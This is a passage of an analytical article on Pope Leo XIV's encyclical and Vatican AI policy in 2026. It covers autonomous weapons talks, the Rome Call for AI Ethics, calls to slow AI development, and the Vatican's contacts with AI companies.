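In paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo calls "just war" theory outdated, though he makes an exception for legitimate self-defence. Christian thinkers have used the theory since Augustine, around the year 400, to judge when war is permissible and how it may be fought. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026) describes Leo as questioning whether the framework is still valid in modern warfare. Francis had already written in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* that the old criteria were very difficult to invoke nowadays.

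Leo also had a current reason to address the subject. The Trump administration had recently appealed to the theory, and Leo had already quarrelled with the administration about the war in Iran and about its religious arguments for fighting, according to Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto* (2026).

A Catholic can object that the exception for self-defence brings back just war theory. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, lists conditions for defending a country by force, which it calls the traditional elements of "just war" doctrine. For instance, the aggressor must be doing lasting and grave damage, and other means of stopping it must have failed. A government still has to consider these conditions to judge whether its self-defence is legitimate. Leo may mainly be objecting to politicians who use the phrase to justify war,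 in which case the conditions could still apply without the name.

The argument against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on who is right about "just war" theory. Leo's exception allows a country under attack to fight, but his rule against entrusting lethal decisions to AI still applies. InfoVaticana noted that the Holy See stayed out of the "just war" debate in its Geneva paper. That same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Bulgaria, said that Leo considers the theory superseded.

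### The weapons talks at the end of 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts landmines and other weapons especially dangerous to civilians. The Holy See is a party to the treaty, which gives it a fuller role in the talks than it has as an observer at the UN General Assembly. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

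The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. In August he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for binding rules. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people on their own, as Silverman reported. A group of government experts adopted its final report on 3 September. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

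In a working paper dated 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end, the Holy See asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons while states negotiate a binding agreement. The agreement would prohibit systems that target people "or whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties" (as quoted by Catholic Culture) and regulate the rest.

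The clause about accidental casualties is stricter than the law of war, which allows an attack that will foreseeably kill some civilians, provided the number is not excessive. The Holy See would not allow an autonomous system to make such an attack. The clause would probably rule out even an autonomous weapon aimed at tanks, because tanks have crews. It would allow little beyond machines that attack other machines, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles.

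The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and produced much less. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year.

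Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language, and the Associated Press described both countries as wanting more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. The activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty, but majority support was not enough under the consensus rule.

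Delay matters because a ban is easier to agree on before many armies depend on the weapons. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

Supporters of a ban could pursue a treaty without waiting for consensus. In 1997 a group of states completed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China, and the Holy See joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would put pressure on armies and manufacturers in countries that stayed out. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.

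## What the popes ask for, and how companies and governments have responded

The Vatican's first large initiative on AI came more than six years before the Geneva conference. It was a set of promises that companies could sign too, unlike a weapons treaty, which only states can join.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, signed the Rome Call with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation ministry. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has short chapters on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles:

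- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: nobody should build bias into a system or act on it.
- Reliability: AI systems must be able to work reliably.
- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

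Signing the Rome Call does not oblige anyone to do anything specific. In the document, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles, and it sets no deadline, audit or penalty. The Call's website is stricter, and according to its page *The call*, the signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, AI systems must be "understandable to all", and someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.

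The difference in wording matters for language models, which Microsoft has built into its main products since 2023. Even researchers only partly understand such a model, so it is not understandable to all. It may still be explainable "in principle", but almost anything meets that standard.

Crux (2025) reported new signatories in every category, including industry, governments, universities and civil society. The networking equipment maker Cisco joined in 2024, and its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, spoke in favour of the principles, according to Catholic News Agency. In July of that year, leaders of other religions signed in Hiroshima, where Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, read out a message from Pope Francis (*Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, 2024). Google, Facebook and Amazon were "notably absent" at the start (Fortune, 2020).

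It is hard to find a signatory that changed its conduct because of the Call. The most likely case involves facial recognition, which the Call names as a technology with a higher risk to human rights. In June 2020, less than four months after both companies signed, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. But Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its system the same week. All three announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing much better than the signing does.

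The signatories' own accounts are not much help. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the signature "affirms our commitment" to focusing on ethical issues, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). A year later, the head of the FAO said in an FAO statement that his organisation used "ethical AI" in its work. IBM points out that the six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, which would mean the Call asked for commitments IBM had already made.

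Critics say voluntary pledges are vague and unenforced, and Fortune expected the Call to meet the same criticism. A pledge can also do harm if a company uses it to persuade a parliament that no law is needed. Fortune noted that some critics had accused the Partnership on AI, an industry group that included Microsoft and IBM, of using its influence to weaken regulation.

The organisers can answer that they never offered the Call as a substitute for law. Its text describes ethical commitment as "a crucial starting point" and adds that "in some cases, legal regulations" are indispensable. They also wanted companies, governments and churches to find a common language. That is a fair defence, but it concedes the critics' main point. The difficulty of applying the principles was still on the agenda when representatives of 36 universities met at a summit described in the University of Notre Dame's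 *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The Academy could easily make signing more demanding, for instance by asking every company to name one product it had changed or dropped because of the principles.

### Algor-ethics

The signatories promised to promote "algor-ethics", which in the Call means the ethical use of AI according to the six principles, starting with the first stage of an algorithm's development. Francis used the word in his peace message for the ethical development of algorithms, in which values guide a technology from the first research to marketing.

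Suppose a hospital wants software to pick out the patients whom a nurse should phone after they go home. If the software predicts how much each patient's care will cost, it will put poor patients too low on the list, because they tend to spend less on care than equally ill patients who are better off. An inspector might discover this after nurses have failed to call those patients for a year. Algor-ethics means asking what the software should predict before anyone writes it, when the hospital can still choose to predict illness instead.

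It does not tell the hospital what to do when two of the principles conflict. For example, to check that the software treats ethnic groups equally, the hospital has to record its patients' ethnicity, which some of them will regard as a breach of their privacy.

### Francis's treaty and Leo's laws

In section 2 of his December 2023 peace message, Francis wrote that it is not sufficient "simply to presume a commitment" from designers to act ethically. He wanted bodies that would examine the ethical problems and protect the people who use AI or are affected by it.

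In section 8 Francis urged the world's nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" to regulate the development and use of AI "in its many forms". States would still regulate AI at home, while international organisations would help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. He wanted the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he asked that the poor and powerless have a say in them.

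A treaty on AI "in its many forms" would have to cover uses as different as spam filters, cancer screening and missile guidance. Governments have found it easier to agree on narrower subjects. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Francis's message did not prompt it, because the negotiations, in which the Holy See took part, had already begun. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security, so it does not cover the uses of AI that worry the popes most.

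In paragraphs 106 to 108 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo asks for robust laws, independent oversight, and data to be managed as a shared good. Oversight is the hardest of these to judge from outside. An inspector who sees only the tests a company chose to run is not meaningfully independent, even if the state pays the inspector's salary.

Acemoglu, the economist who thought the encyclical should have gone further, wants concrete measures instead of moral exhortation, including antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI that helps people do their work. Leo could reply that an encyclical addresses every country and cannot draft a competition law for each. Still, a minister who fully agreed with paragraphs 106 to 108 would have to do most of the work of turning them into policy.

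### Data as a shared good

The idea that data should be a shared good fits an old Catholic principle, which holds that private property is legitimate but that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, so owners have duties to people who own nothing. The principle suits data better than land, because two farmers can't plough the same field at once, but a thousand research groups can learn from the same set of X-rays.

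If fifty hospitals held ten million X-rays between them, they could sell exclusive access to one company, which would then have the only good diagnostic software and could charge the hospitals what it liked. They could instead share the images through a trust that would let any qualified developer use them on the same terms and require developers to offer their software cheaply to poor countries.

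The patients never agreed to either arrangement, so the trust would have to strictly limit who could see the shared X-rays, which takes money and staff. Sharing data would also do little to reduce the concentration of computing power, because a small company with ten million X-rays still has to pay for chips. It might be able to afford enough for a diagnostic tool, but almost certainly not for a leading general-purpose model.

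### Disarming AI

Leo's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI be "disarmed". He wants to free it from military, commercial and geopolitical races and from monopoly control. In this sense, a company that releases a model before finishing its tests because a competitor is about to release one is part of an arms race, even if it never sells to an army.

At the launch of the encyclical, Leo XIV said he had deliberately chosen such a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. In the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he compared the task to nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked, and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

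The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful up to a point. Governments limited a technology they were racing to develop, even while distrusting each other. But inspectors can count warheads, and the uranium in most power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb. A language model that summarises medical records can also summarise intercepted phone calls, and anyone who steals a copy can run it elsewhere. Disarming AI would therefore depend on rules about how people use it and on some control over the chips, which are easier to track because they are physical objects.

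"Disarming, however, is not enough," Leo added. "We must build." He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he learned that rebuilding also means restoring trust among the people who lost their homes.

### What Leo has said about pace

In September 2026 several large AI companies, including Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. That month, an Associated Press story in the Chicago Sun-Times (2026) said Leo had already called for "a slowdown of the technology" in his encyclical.

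In paragraph 106 Leo writes only that responsibility may require "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". Slowing adoption doesn't necessarily slow development. If a hospital waits a year before it lets software read X-rays, the laboratory that makes the software can spend that year training a stronger version. If the laboratory paused instead, the hospital could keep using the software it had. Slower adoption would reduce the laboratory's income, but this might slow development only a little while investors are willing to pay in advance.

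In paragraph 107 he wants a politics "capable of slowing things down". This phrase doesn't mention "adopting", so it can cover the development of AI too. He is asking for the ability to slow AI, which someone can want without wanting a slowdown. Even this is a bigger demand than it looks, because governments mostly lack that ability. To slow the training of a model, a government has to know that the training is happening and have the legal power to stop it, and it will want evidence that rival countries are stopping too.

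Campaigners have asked the Church for much more. In October 2024, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told a forum at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that the Church must advocate a pause on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, the journalist McLellan reported. Tegmark's audience would have understood artificial general intelligence as AI that surpasses people at many kinds of mental work. The pause would last until someone worked out how to control such systems, which might never happen.

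Leo did not endorse a pause of this kind, or a ban on superintelligence, in the encyclical's passages on pace or in his October speech to AI researchers. He called for talks at his press conference on 28 September. He has explicitly asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, so he is evidently willing to call for a ban when he wants one.

Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, credits Leo with discussing a pause long before the September argument. That is reasonable if "pause" includes a school or hospital taking its time with AI, but misleading if readers think of laboratories that stop training models, which is what most people were arguing about. Two Catholic specialists interviewed by Christian (2026) in *Experts* took a middle position. They thought the companies' calls for a slowdown were worth heeding and that the Church was already helping to shape the discussion.

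### The speeches of autumn 2026

Leo spoke about AI often during these weeks. In August he had told the International Catholic Legislators Network that its theme, human dignity and AI, was one of the defining questions of the age (*To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, 2026). Its members can vote on laws, which made them an unusually practical audience for him. On 21 September Reuters reported his appeal for AI that does not foster divisions (*Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

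On 24 September Leo XIV received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences at the Vatican. In his speech, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026), he hoped that AI would improve the diagnosis of disease and strengthen food and energy systems. He then listed its dangers, including surveillance, manipulation, cyberattacks and the "enormous amounts of energy and water" that current systems need. Much of the speech was about climate change. For both AI and climate change, he said that scientists should consider the consequences of their choices from the outset and that societies should prepare before disaster strikes.

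The next day he addressed UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its member states had adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

Leo gave the season's most substantial speech on 30 October, at a Vatican meeting of AI researchers and other experts. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with Tegmark's institute. Two of Leo's five points, that machines are not persons and that people must never delegate certain decisions, repeated what he and Francis had said about responsibility and weapons.

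Leo's first point was that the future of AI is not predetermined, so people are responsible for guiding, changing and, "when necessary", rejecting its applications. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He was ranking two kinds of system and did not say that anyone should forbid the second, though a campaigner against superintelligence could quote that sentence with some justification. His fourth point was that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, especially those most in need.

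He called the fifth "perhaps the most urgent". In the English text quoted in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), Leo said that we already know many of the right ethical principles but lack "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice", above all international ones. These institutions would need shared standards and independent oversight, and people would have to be able to challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

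This was a frank thing for a pope to say to a meeting organised by the Academy that had launched the Rome Call six years earlier. It is also the least developed part of his proposal. If a Kenyan nurse lost her job because of faulty software that a Californian company trained and an Irish subsidiary sold, Leo's institution would have to decide which country's standards apply, obtain the company's records and make somebody compensate her. He did not say whether the UN should create it or whether powerful states could veto its decisions. The weapons talks three weeks later showed how much this matters.

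### Dealings with AI companies

The Vatican had been talking to the technology industry well before the encyclical, partly through the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings between technologists and Church representatives. Francis addressed the participants in March 2023. He cited that address in the peace message nine months later, when he called for bodies to examine the ethics of AI.

In May 2026 Leo set up a Vatican study group on AI, the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Four dicasteries (Vatican departments) and three pontifical academies sent representatives to its first meeting on 17 June, according to *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, 2026). They discussed listing existing projects, writing guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI, and perhaps starting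 a website. The commission has no power over companies, but the guidelines could still be useful because they would oblige the Vatican to follow the kind of rules it recommends to others.

The most conspicuous contact was at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May. Leo presented the encyclical himself, which popes do not usually do. One of the other speakers was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research into what happens inside neural networks. Leo thanked him "in a special way" and accepted Olah's "invitation to walk together" in the Church's name.

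One can see Olah's appearance as outside scrutiny of a laboratory. Leo had signed the encyclical ten days earlier, so Olah's speech could not soften it. Olah also had to speak alongside a text in which Leo argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality, as people at Olah's company do. Olah studies the inner workings of these systems, which Leo says remain unknown. If the Church wants to understand them, it has to talk to people who study them, many of whom work for AI companies.

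The less flattering reading is that Leo lent his prestige to Anthropic, which sells AI to customers who care whether they can trust it. For such a company, a pope's thanks are an unusually valuable endorsement. A book launch is also a poor place for scrutiny, which normally involves awkward questions and the possibility of a bad result. The event was closer to diplomacy than to inspection, and ABC News described it as part of a Vatican effort to engage Silicon Valley about the human costs of AI.

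The second reading better describes the day itself. Whether the contact becomes scrutiny depends on how the Vatican responds when Anthropic acts against the encyclical, especially whether it is willing to criticise the company by name. Leo has at least not limited his contacts to people friendly to the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke at the October meeting and said that leading developers admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*.

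### Reactions

People who want to slow or redirect AI have mostly welcomed Leo as an ally, although he has not adopted their proposals. Tegmark said in October that the Vatican could help steer AI "onto a better pro-human path", and he suggested measures that the Vatican's commission could propose. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, agreed with many of them and called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders".

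Companies have found it easier to endorse principles than to accept outside control. On the plane from France, Leo mentioned a report that the chipmaker Nvidia was introducing guardrails into AI, and noted that the company had previously resisted outside regulation. Anthropic's call for a slowdown is a partial exception, since a real slowdown would cost the company money. The call came four months after the encyclical, but Anthropic gave the speed of the technology as its reason, and there is no sign that Leo persuaded the company.

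The US government has given Leo the least of what he asks for. President Trump has dismissed both the warnings and the calls for regulation, although he said he planned a late dinner with Anthropic's Dario Amodei the evening before Leo's press conference. Most of the companies that Leo wants governments to be able to slow down are American, so slowing them would need Washington's support, but Trump wants them to move faster than Chinese companies.
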